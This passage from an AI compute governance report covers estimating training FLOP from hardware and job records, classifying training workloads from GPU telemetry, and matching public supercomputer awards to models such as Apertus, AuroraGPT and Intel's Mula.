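A developer may also have used more than one account. Heim and colleagues warn that customers could avoid a reporting threshold by training part of a model with one provider and continuing with another. They therefore advise providers to calculate the rate of computing as well as the total. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for its strictest rules, in 90 days, a developer needs about 1.3 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 3,700 H100s at 35% utilisation. A customer who used that much hardware with one provider for only 30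 days would compute at the same rate but stay well below the threshold.

The compute recorded on an account may also be lower than the total the European Commission counts for the model. When a developer builds on an existing model's parameters, the Commission includes the compute used to train them, wherever that took place. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. An account that used little compute could therefore produce a model with a very large total under the Commission's rules.

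### Worked conversions

**A block of 2,048 H100s for 40 days.** At 40% utilisation, the calculation is:

2,048 × 3,456,000 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about two-fifths of the compute used for Apertus. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a cluster of the same size for its V3 model, though with H800 chips, according to Erben and colleagues.

The largest Fast Lane award is 50,000 GPU-hours, or 180 million GPU-seconds. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that comes to about 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the Commission's figure for a model with 3.8 billion parameters. On MI250X accelerators, the same number of hours at the same utilisation would yield 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. An analyst therefore needs to know which machine was used to convert an award from GPU-hours to FLOP.

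**All of Frontier.** At 35% utilisation, its 39,424 accelerators would perform about 5.3 × 10^18 operations per second:

10^25 ÷ (5.3 × 10^18) = 1.9 million seconds, or about 22 days

No ordinary project could get the whole machine for that long. The run would take about 5.2 million node-hours, more than two and a half times the top of INCITE's usual range. An award of 2 million node-hours would provide about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 60% of the compute used to train Apertus. That award would include more accelerator-hours than the main Apertus run used, but each MI250X has only about 39% of an H100's peak speed.

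The same formula gives a lower chip count than Heim and colleagues, who estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip, about 38,000 H100s would be enough, and 60,000 would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

Heim and colleagues do not state which version of the H100 or what peak speed they used. The slower PCIe card would explain only part of the gap, since 60,000 of those would still perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For the faster version, an unstated assumption that the hardware is idle about a third of the time would explain the gap. Whatever the reason, 60,000 is too high to use as a minimum. An investigator who looked only for clusters of at least that size would miss smaller ones that could train a 10^26 FLOP model in the same time.

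### How far the estimate can be out

Utilisation is usually the largest uncertainty. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, based on a 2022 source. The European Commission assumes 50% in its examples. In Apertus, a recent large run with figures from 2025, each GPU processed 723 tokens per second at about 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. That is about 3.2 × 10^14 operations per second, or 33% utilisation of the H100's 16-bit peak.

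A range of 20% to 50% covers all these figures except the top of Erben and colleagues' range. The table shows how the results above change between 20% and 50%.

| Utilisation | 2,048 H100s for 40 days (FLOP) | 50,000 H100-hours (FLOP) | 60,000 H100s for 90 days (FLOP) | Frontier: days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 0.9 × 10^26 | 38 |
| 30% | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 26 |
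| 40% | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 19 |
| 50% | 3.5 × 10^24 | 8.9 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 15 |

Number format can change the estimate by up to another factor of two. The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, and an H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Erben and colleagues describe 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least publicly, but note that 8-bit training shows promise. Accounting records do not include the format a program used. If a run used 8-bit operations throughout and achieved the same share of the higher peak, an estimate based on the 16-bit peak would be half the true figure.

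Idle time has the opposite effect, making the compute estimate too high. Utilisation figures based on processing speed describe a run while it is working, so they leave out time spent on repairs and restarts. These losses vary widely. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only 1% when Meta trained Llama 3, whereas the Apertus team expected overheads to lengthen its run by about half, to 90 days. An analyst who assumed that 4,096 GPUs had worked at 33% utilisation for all 90 days would get about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than 50% above the team's own count and would wrongly put the model over the EU threshold. Job records reduce this problem because they leave out the gaps between jobs, whereas a cloud reservation includes them.

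For a run with known chips, known job times and 16-bit training, a reasonable central estimate assumes 35% utilisation, and the true figure should be within about 43% of that estimate. If the number format is unknown and the hardware may have been idle for up to a third of the time, the range widens to about 0.4 to 2.9 times the central estimate. For 2,048 H100s over 40 days, the central estimate is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the wider range is about 9 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

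Apertus provides a check on the narrower range. Its 6 million GPU-hours convert to between 4.3 × 10^24 and 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% to 50% utilisation. Both the team's own count and the EU threshold are inside that range, so someone with only the job records could not tell which side of the threshold the model was on.

Developers can estimate training compute much more accurately than outsiders because they know their own utilisation, number format, parameters and tokens. The European Commission expects their estimates to be accurate to within 30%. If a developer publishes its parameter and token counts, an outsider can compare the hardware estimate with the estimate from 6 × parameters × tokens. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when the analyst has to guess some of the inputs. An outsider who knows only the hardware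 and the hours can be confident that a run was above or below a legal threshold only if the central estimate differs from the threshold by a factor of about three or more.

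## Telling model training from other work

A customer can use 10^25 FLOP to train a language model, simulate the climate, or answer questions from the public, so an investigator needs evidence other than the total to tell these uses apart. Researchers call this task workload classification, where a workload is any job or program that a computer runs.

Heim and colleagues divide AI work into four stages. In design, developers try different models and datasets. In training, a model learns from a very large dataset. In enhancement, developers refine the trained model, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In deployment, they serve the model to users by running inference, which means computing the finished model's answers. Anyone trying to identify who trains a large model has to distinguish training from the other three stages, and from simulations, graphics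 and other work that runs on accelerators.

### How a large training run differs

During training, the accelerators repeat the same step many thousands of times and exchange results after each one. This keeps the load fairly steady and produces regular bursts of traffic between nodes. Very little traffic goes to the internet, because the training data is usually already in the cluster's storage.

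A company that serves a model to the public typically runs many copies of it, each on one or a few nodes. The copies handle separate requests and exchange little data with each other. Their load rises and falls with demand, and requests and answers constantly pass over the internet.

| | Large training run | Fine-tuning | Serving a model | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerators** | Thousands or tens of thousands, linked | Usually far fewer | A few per copy, sometimes thousands in total | From one to a whole machine |
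| **Duration** | Weeks or months | Often hours or days | Open-ended | Often hours or days |
| **Load** | Fairly steady | Fairly steady | Follows demand | Depends on the program |
| **Traffic between nodes** | Heavy, in a repeating pattern | Similar pattern, fewer nodes | Little between copies | Often heavy |
| **Internet traffic** | Little | Little | Constant | Little |

The first column largely follows what Heim and colleagues expected of the largest training runs in 2024. They did not measure these features. Fine-tuning uses the same cycle as training, so it differs mainly in size and duration. Large simulations are easier to distinguish from training because many need 64-bit arithmetic, while language model training mostly uses 16-bit arithmetic.

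Some training now looks more like serving a model to users. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, which is inference, and learns from the scores they receive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge.

### From billing records to chip measurements

The coarsest evidence is the billing records of what hardware a customer requested and how long they kept it. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer who requests tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. The records also show whether the customer had enough computing capacity for a run of a given size. Using them exposes no additional customer information, but they cannot distinguish a training cluster from an equally large one that serves a model.

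Telemetry can help tell model training from other work, and many public centres already collect a lot of it. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) analysed a year of data from Summit, a former Oak Ridge machine, with more than 100 measurements per node every second. On Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, monitoring software reads the accelerators' counters every 10 seconds. The readings include the node and the time but no job number, so *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) used Slurm's job records to look up which job was running on each node at the time.

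These counters cover several of the features in the table. Separate counters show how busy the chip's 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit units are, and others measure traffic between accelerators. Cankur and colleagues also calculate how unsteady an accelerator's load is:

Unsteadiness = 1 − (average load ÷ peak load)

An accelerator with an average load of 90% and a peak of 95% scores 0.05, while one that averages 40% and peaks at 90% scores 0.56. A job gets the score of its least steady accelerator. The researchers designed this measure to find wasted capacity, but a low score over several weeks on thousands of accelerators would also be good reason to suspect training.

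A long training run would probably stand out on Perlmutter, because training keeps GPUs active almost constantly. The typical job there with more than 512 GPUs kept them active only about 20% of the time.

Finer measurements have a higher privacy cost:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and hours billed | Whether a large run was possible | Nothing the provider did not already have |
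| Power and network traffic of a cluster | Steadiness, which nodes work together, internet use | When and how intensively the customer works |
| Activity of individual chips | Type of arithmetic, memory use, repeating steps | Possibly the design of the model |
| Code and data | What the program does | Trade secrets and personal data |

Heim and colleagues exclude the last row and acknowledge that chip measurements could also reveal something about the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that a model answering questions about sport will look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. That seems plausible for the content of a conversation, but a model's design is less well protected, as the MIT experiments described below show.

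Very detailed measurements can also slow the customer's work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a monitoring method whose profiling tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a program's running time, which makes it impractical for a training run that already takes three months.

### A process for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues propose that providers combine coarse and fine evidence with information from the customer:

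1. List the hardware configurations on offer that could train a frontier model at reasonable cost and speed. The list may be short, since providers tend to specialise in particular hardware.
2. Collect examples of known workloads on each of these configurations, or simulate them, and label each one with its type. Providers with similar hardware can pool their examples.
3. Set thresholds that separate the types, or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort workloads from the labelled examples. Test it on the collected data.
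4. When a customer requests or already uses one of the listed configurations, check who the customer is.
5. Ask the customer to declare what the hardware is for, and what any sufficiently large workload is doing.
6. Check the declaration by running the classifier on the customer's workloads, and investigate further where the result is uncertain.

Declarations make the classifier's job easier because it only has to check whether the measurements fit the stated use, rather than identify an unknown program from among all possible programs. A customer who declares a public chatbot but has a steady load and almost no internet traffic would need to explain the mismatch. Public supercomputing centres already collect research proposals, which are similar to declarations, so their staff could compare a project's telemetry with the proposed work.

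An inspector with more access could re-run part of the declared work and see if the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets two conditions for such a check. The declared program must produce the claimed results, and it must be impractical to prepare a convincing declaration without having run it. This method intrudes on privacy the most, because the inspector needs the code and data.

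The classifier is the weakest part of the process. Heim and colleagues support it with several experiments, but most of them did not test whether a job was a large training run.

### What the MIT Supercloud experiments classified

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides measurements from 3,430 labelled jobs on a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers created the labelled examples by running 26 variants of well-known AI models themselves. The models came from ten families, including image classifiers, language models and networks for studying molecules. Seven sensor readings tracked each GPU's activity, memory use, temperature and power draw. The challenge was to identify the variant from one minute of these readings.

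The best of the team's own classifiers was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It was right 93% of the time using a minute of data from the middle of each job. With data from the first minute, no method did better than about 83%. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs begin with steps such as loading data, which are much the same for every model.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used readings from the whole of each job instead. They divided the readings into 100 or 1,000 equal periods and calculated the average or the variation within each. This raised accuracy to just over 95%, the figure Heim and colleagues cite.

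Every labelled job in these experiments was a training job, so the classifiers never had to distinguish training from simulation or serving. They also did not have to recognise large runs, because the cluster's GPU section had only 448 older V100 chips, about a ninth of the number of GPUs that the Apertus team used at once. The 95% figure therefore measures how well a classifier can tell one small model's training from another's, and does not show how many reportable runs a provider would catch.

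The 95% figure may also overstate how well the classifier does the task it was tested on. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 sets of readings. Weiss and colleagues split these sets between training and testing, and they do not mention keeping all the sets from one job together. GPUs working on the same job often behave almost identically, so if a job's readings were in both the training and test data, the classifier could score well partly by recognising jobs it had already seen.

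Heim and colleagues also note that researchers who run their own examples use more standardised software and data than real customers do, and that these studies covered few types and sizes of hardware. They think even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

The MIT result is troubling for privacy, though. Readings as basic as temperature and power draw were enough to identify which of 26 model variants a developer was training, at least when the classifier had been trained on examples of each. A developer with a secret new design would have reason to object to a provider keeping and sharing such readings.

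### Identifying programs by power draw alone

Power is attractive evidence because an operator can measure it without installing anything on the customer's nodes. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tried to identify programs from a single electricity sensor on a rack of 36 nodes at Lawrence Berkeley. They wanted to help centres catch misuse, as when researchers mined digital currency on a US National Science Foundation machine in 2014.

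Researchers recorded 50 runs of each of 12 scientific test programs and trained a random forest on the patterns in the electrical current. Two programs finished too quickly to use. Of the other ten, the classifier recognised three perfectly when nothing else was running on the rack. It found only 3% of the samples of a fourth program. It found all the samples of a fifth, but was wrong about five out of six times when it named that program. The paper's headline figures are precision (the share of identifications that are correct) of up to 97% and recall (the share of true cases found) of 95%, but these apply to particular programs.

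To imitate a busy rack, Copos and Peisert added together recordings of different programs. This generally made programs harder to identify, but some that used a lot of power remained easy to recognise even with ten others in the background, which is encouraging for finding large training runs. However, the method struggled with programs whose power draw was nearly constant, and a steady load is one of the expected signs of training. The rack had no accelerators and ran no AI programs, so the experiment does not show which effect would be stronger for training.

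*Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024), by Oak Ridge researchers, describes a system for whole supercomputers that sorts finished jobs by their power use over time and puts those that match no known pattern in an "unknown" group. A real machine needs such a group because users will always run programs that nobody has labelled. The system's categories are patterns of power use, so an analyst would still have to find out which of them correspond to training.

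### Newer studies that test for training itself

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how to reliably tell training, inference and other work apart as an unanswered research question. Two years later, Rahman and Tajdari took nine basic readings from each GPU once a second, including activity, memory use, power and temperature, and trained a random forest to detect whether the GPU was training a model.

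Rahman and Tajdari's data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. The runs included training, fine-tuning, inference with language models of up to hundreds of billions of parameters, simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work as training. Nearly half of the training runs were deliberately disguised, and they found that some disguised runs on single GPUs were much harder to detect than ordinary training.

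The classifier also worked well on types of GPU that were not in its training data. After training on eight types, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. This would help a provider that had just installed new chips and had few labelled examples from them.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that training has a physical signature that is hard to remove. Because of the backward pass, training on a given number of tokens uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same tokens. This is a good reason to expect a difference, but a monitor cannot see how many tokens a chip has processed, so it has to infer the difference from the pattern of the readings.

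The experiment's runs were tiny compared with those that interest regulators. No run used more than eight GPUs, and all 1,404 together took about 117 GPU-hours, or five GPU-minutes each on average. The main Apertus run took about 6 million GPU-hours. The researchers also ran all the programs themselves, so the test did not include the variety of real customers' work. And because they counted fine-tuning as training, a provider could not tell from the classifier's alarm alone whether a customer was building a new model or adjusting an old one, and would have to judge that from the size and length of the run.

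Other recent studies used real clusters but tested other things. Cankur and colleagues studied 75,703 jobs that ordinary users ran on Perlmutter in March 2025. They sorted the jobs by whether calculation speed or memory speed limited them, and did not label any as training. *Minos* (2026) groups GPU programs on research clusters by power use and performance to predict how programs will behave. Its examples include training and inference with a 7-billion-parameter language model, but some of the test programs were smaller than normal because of the clusters' time limits. None of these studies tested a training detector on customers' jobs in a production cluster, or on a run anywhere near frontier scale.

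All these methods also depend on trustworthy readings. A cloud company can usually trust its own sensors, but a regulator has less reason to trust readings sent from a developer's private data centre. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current GPUs provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and explores timing and memory tests as an additional source. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that future chips could issue signed certificates of a workload's size or running time, which would also mean the developer need not hand over detailed logs.

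### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are large training runs. Its classifier detects 95% of the training runs (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the other jobs (its specificity). It would flag about 19 training runs and 499 other jobs, so about 96% of the flagged jobs would be false alarms.

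- True alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- False alarms: 9,980 × 0.05 = 499

The classifier raises 518 alarms, of which only 19 (fewer than 4%) are correct. Staff would have to investigate about 27 jobs for each training run they found. Specificity would have to reach about 99.8% for half of the alarms to be correct.

Even with a better classifier, one with the error rates of Rahman and Tajdari's, the centre would get about 20 true alarms and 305 false ones, so 94% of alarms would still be wrong. Their classifier had a precision of 97% in their test, where more than half of the data was training, but its precision would be far lower on a machine where training is rare.

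Filtering by size first works much better, because it removes most of the other jobs before the classifier can misclassify them. On Perlmutter, 85% of jobs used a single node with four GPUs. If the invented centre has the same proportion, ignoring single-node jobs leaves 1,500 jobs. A stricter filter for both size and duration might leave 100. The table is calculated as if all 20 training runs pass each filter and the classifier's error rates stay at 5%.

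| Jobs tested | Training runs | Other jobs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 20 | 9,980 | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| 1,500 on more than one node | 20 | 1,480 | 19 | 74 | 20% |
| 100 large and long | 20 | 80 | 19 | 4 | 83% |

The assumed error rate is probably too low for the last row. The non-training jobs that pass a strict filter are the ones most like training runs, such as large simulations that keep thousands of accelerators busy for days. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of all non-training jobs might flag 15% of these, causing 12 false alarms instead of 4. Even then, more than 60% of the alarms would be correct.

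The filter also has to apply to whole chains of jobs, because time limits on public machines prevent a single job from running for several weeks. Someone looking for runs of at least 10^25 FLOP on H100s could ignore any chain that used less than about 5.6 million GPU-hours, assuming 16-bit training at no more than 50% utilisation.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so its users can set the threshold for an alarm according to how they weigh missed runs against false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to prefer fewer because each one may offend a legitimate customer. With only 100 candidates left, the company could also ask all of them for a declaration, including the 77 that raised no alarm. This might reveal the one training run in 20 that the classifier had missed.

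## Naming the trainer from public allocation records

Funders publish lists of the projects that win time on public supercomputers, and teams that plan to train a model often say so in the project's title. An investigator may therefore be able to find out who trained a model on one of these machines without telemetry or a classifier. The lists are good evidence for models from universities and government laboratories, but almost useless for the largest commercial ones.

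The INCITE (2026) fact sheets list each project's lead investigator, co-investigators and hours. One lists 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora for Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University to work on "foundation models" in drug discovery. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Two of Piquemal's three co-investigators work at Qubit Pharmaceuticals, so the fact sheet also shows that a company is involved.

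### Matching an award to a model

An investigator who has a model and wants to find the award behind it, or the reverse, can compare them in five steps:

1. Search project titles and summaries for terms such as "foundation model" and "language model".
2. Check that the award began before the model's release, with enough time for training.
3. Compare the machine and chips with those in the model's technical report.
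4. Convert the award into FLOP and check that the model would fit within it.
5. Look for the same people among the model's authors, and for the project number in their acknowledgements.

A project number is the strongest evidence because the team supplies it. Comparing FLOP can rule out an award too small to have trained the model, but many unrelated awards will be large enough.

A title search finds many models that have nothing to do with language. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *2025 Award List*, for example, includes foundation models for crystals and for molecular epidemiology. An exact name search can also miss awards when spellings differ. The Argonne list gives the leader of the crystals project as Venkatasubramanian Viswanathan of the University of Michigan. INCITE's 2026 announcement lists a Venkatasubramanian "Vishwananath" of the same university, with 1 million node-hours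 on Aurora for foundation models for materials. They are almost certainly the same person.

*AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model, gives the figures needed to convert Aurora awards from node-hours to FLOP. Each node has six GPUs, each with a 16-bit peak of 458 trillion operations per second. At 35% utilisation, a node-hour yields about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP, so the Michigan award of a million node-hours yields about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half the compute used for Apertus.

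### Apertus on Alps

Apertus is the clearest case because its developers published nearly everything needed to check the match. It came out of the Swiss AI Initiative, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. According to its *4th Large Project Call* (2026), the initiative started in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps and a grant of 20 million Swiss francs.

The Swiss AI Initiative planned to spread those hours over ten research activities, five of them on models for particular fields, and EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus*, credits the hours to the language model and the other models together. An investigator who assumed that all the hours went into one model would estimate about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation, which is above the EU threshold, whereas Apertus took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP.

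The hours fit the award, since the main run used about 6 million of them, or 60% of the original commitment.

The dates fit less well. The initiative's first phase was due to end in September 2024, but the team removed data from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, so the main run on this data cannot have started before then. An investigator who required training to fall within the announced phase would have rejected the right award.

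The proposal could have misled an investigator as well. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the team first planned to train on 9 trillion tokens and later extended the run to 15 trillion. By the usual rule, training the 70-billion-parameter model as first planned would have taken 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 40% less than the extended run.

Someone with the job records could also tell the 70-billion-parameter run from the 8-billion one by when the number of nodes doubled. The team doubled it after 4.4 trillion tokens for the larger model and 8 trillion for the smaller. If the speed per GPU stayed the same, the jump would come about 45% of the way through the larger model's running time and 70% of the way through the smaller one's. The records would also include work the team discarded. At one point the team switched to 8-bit arithmetic, trained on about 300 billion tokens, saw the model's error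 rise sharply and went back to an earlier saved version of the model.

For most purposes, EPFL and ETH Zurich trained Apertus, working with CSCS. CSCS supplied the machine, and its engineers tuned the software for the run. Broader and narrower answers are also reasonable. The technical report lists ten affiliations, including a law firm whose staff advised the project, while an appendix lists twelve people for pretraining, the main stage of training.

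The same three organisations released a new version on 24 July 2026, which they also trained on Alps (CSCS, 2026). It again includes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so an investigator can no longer identify the version by machine and size and has to rely on dates.

The new version's technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), also shows how much time a run can lose inside its jobs. While training, the larger model achieved 20% to 33% of peak speed. Start-up, saving and loading, and stalls before failures made progress roughly 30% slower over each full segment of the run. An analyst converting this model's job hours to compute should therefore assume only about 14% to 23% utilisation. Assuming 35% would overestimate the compute by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5.

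### AuroraGPT on Aurora

Argonne's 2025 list includes AuroraGPT, a project that aims to build a large foundation model for science. Rick Stevens of Argonne and the University of Chicago leads it. INCITE awarded the project 920,000 node-hours, with 770,000 on Aurora and 150,000 on Polaris, an older Argonne machine with different GPUs. Treating the whole award as time on Aurora would overstate the Aurora part by about a fifth.

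The 770,000 node-hours on Aurora would yield about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation. The project's web page, Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT*, shows the training curve of a model called AuroraGPT-7B-2T, for 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training that model took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of what the node-hours would yield.

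A set of slides on the project, *AuroraGPT*, shows that this run used 64 nodes. It also shows two runs that each trained a 2-billion-parameter version on 7 trillion tokens, using 256 and 520 nodes. Each also comes to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the three runs together would account for less than a tenth of the award. The rest may have gone to other models, tests or failed runs, or gone unused. Thakur (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, describes a plan to train a series of increasingly powerful models, but the award lists do not show how many hours went to each.

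The evidence identifies Argonne as the trainer, but the 7-billion-parameter run may not have used this award. The run would have taken about 16 days on 64 nodes at 35% utilisation, and its training curve already appears in slides that the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025) prepared for a training event that May. The team could have trained the model early in 2025 under the INCITE award, or earlier with other machine time. Thakur calls AuroraGPT an internal project that Argonne pays for from its own research funds, so an award of machine time may be only part of its support.

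### Intel's Mula models and the gaps in the lists

Some trainers on public machines do not appear in the award lists. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes five language models, called Mula, that a team at Intel trained on Aurora. The paper acknowledges access from Argonne but does not name an award, and Argonne's 2025 list has no project with a lead investigator from Intel.

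There are several possible explanations. Intel made Aurora's GPUs and may have had access as a supplier. The team may have worked under somebody else's project, or used discretionary time. Argonne publishes only what it calls a "sampling" of its discretionary projects, and it omits the hours for both these and the projects in Aurora's early science programme. The Mula models were small enough for any of these routes. At 35% utilisation, all five would have needed only about 21,000 node-hours, not counting the team's other experiments.

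Time that companies buy may be harder still to find, because a centre that sells time has no award to announce.

The largest Mula model has 220 billion parameters but took only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, because it uses about 10 billion parameters per token and the team stopped after 100 billion tokens. The smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens and took five times as much compute.

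The table compares the models with the awards. The award figures assume 35% utilisation.

| Model | Machine | Published award | Award in FLOP | Model in FLOP | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Alps | Over 10 million GPU-hours for ten activities | 1.2 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | Initiative and project number in the technical report |
| AuroraGPT-7B | Aurora | 770,000 node-hours | 2.7 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^22 | Model's name on the project's web page |
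| Mula-1B | Aurora | None found | – | 3.1 × 10^22 | None, but the paper identifies Intel |

Adding up an award list can also introduce errors. Argonne's 2025 list has two identical entries for a study of a research reactor, each with 150,000 node-hours at Argonne and 550,000 at Lawrence Berkeley. It also has two entries for a protein-modelling project called OpenFold, with 1.75 million and 100,000 node-hours. An analyst would have to find out whether the smaller figure is a separate award or a mistake before adding the two.

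### Europe's challenge winners

Competition announcements make it easy to name the trainers, but they may not show how much computing each one got. In June 2024, the European Commission announced the winners of its Large AI Grand Challenge. Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC's Large AI Grand Challenge* names all four. They shared €1 million and 8 million "computational hours" on two supercomputers, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, to develop models over the following 12 months (LUMI).

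LUMI's announcement does not define the hours. If they were accelerator-hours and the four companies spent them all on LUMI, which has the same accelerators as Frontier, their combined total would be about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation, less than the compute for Apertus. If they were node-hours, the total would be four times as high. Accounts of the prize differ on the number of recipients. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports "four – plus one" start-ups and three supercomputers.

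An investigator can therefore link these companies to the machines, but would need each company's technical report to work out what it trained and how much compute it used.

### None of the largest known models came from a public award

The models that matter most to regulators are much larger. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They come from 12 companies, and none from a university, a government laboratory or a public consortium. Epoch AI does not list the machine for each model, so the list alone cannot prove that no company used a public one. But there is no sign that any of the 33 was trained on a shared public machine, and the best estimate is that none was.

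The compute figures are uncertain. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it could not confidently rule out another 22 models. For many models without published details, it estimated compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. These errors affect which models belong on the list, but not whether a model is a company's or a public one.

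Epoch AI's search might have missed a weak model from a university, because it looked most closely at companies with enough hardware and at models with high test scores. However, a public team would have little reason to keep such a large run secret. Apertus used only about two-thirds of the threshold compute, and in 2025 its developers called it the largest fully open language model. The list also leaves out more than a year of commercial releases, since its newest models date from mid-2025.

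Award sizes make it even less likely that a public model has been overlooked. The largest award at a single centre on Argonne's 2025 list is 3,846,000 node-hours at Oak Ridge, which Thomas Blum of the University of Connecticut received for particle physics. On Frontier, that would yield about 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation. A language-model team that spent all of that award on one run would have trained a model with only about 10% more compute than Apertus. Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch AI's list, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 68 times as much as Apertus.

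Public supercomputers were once much closer in performance to the leading company machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that companies owned less than 40% of the computing performance of AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest belonged to machines with mixed ownership or funding. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. By March 2025, El Capitan, a US government machine and the largest known public one, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, which belongs to the AI company xAI.

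These shares come from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues think it covers government machines better than private ones, so the true shift may be even larger. Owners and users can also differ, since universities rent from commercial clouds and the Intel team trained on a government machine. Even so, an investigator who relied on public award lists in 2025 would have searched a small and shrinking part of the world's AI computing.

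### New public programmes

The US government has since put more money into AI for science. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) describes the first large awards in a DOE programme that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. DOE published the full list of projects, but the announcement gives dollars rather than machine time, so it helps little in estimating compute. The $320 million is less than 5% of the $7 billion that Pilz and colleagues estimate the hardware in Colossus cost.

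An investigator who searches only lead institutions can miss most of the companies involved. In a DOE round that appears to belong to the same programme, companies lead only 19 of the 278 awards, but 157 companies take part (AAU, an association of research universities), so this search would miss at least 138 of them. The published list also covers projects that DOE selected for negotiations, so some may never receive an award.

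The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to computing, also supports model training. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that one of its scientists, Pei Zhang, received NAIRR computing time to train a foundation model of turbulence. Awards like this add named trainers to the public record, but mostly for specialised scientific models.

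Switzerland continues to award large amounts of computing time for general models. The Swiss AI Initiative awarded 8.5 million GPU-hours in its third call for large projects, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* (2026). At 35% utilisation, those hours would total just over 10^25 FLOP, so a single model could cross the threshold only if one team received nearly all of them.

The most likely exception is the European project EUROPA. In June 2026, it won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to select one team to train a model with more than 400 billion parameters. The Italian company Domyn leads the consortium, which will make the model openly available in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)).

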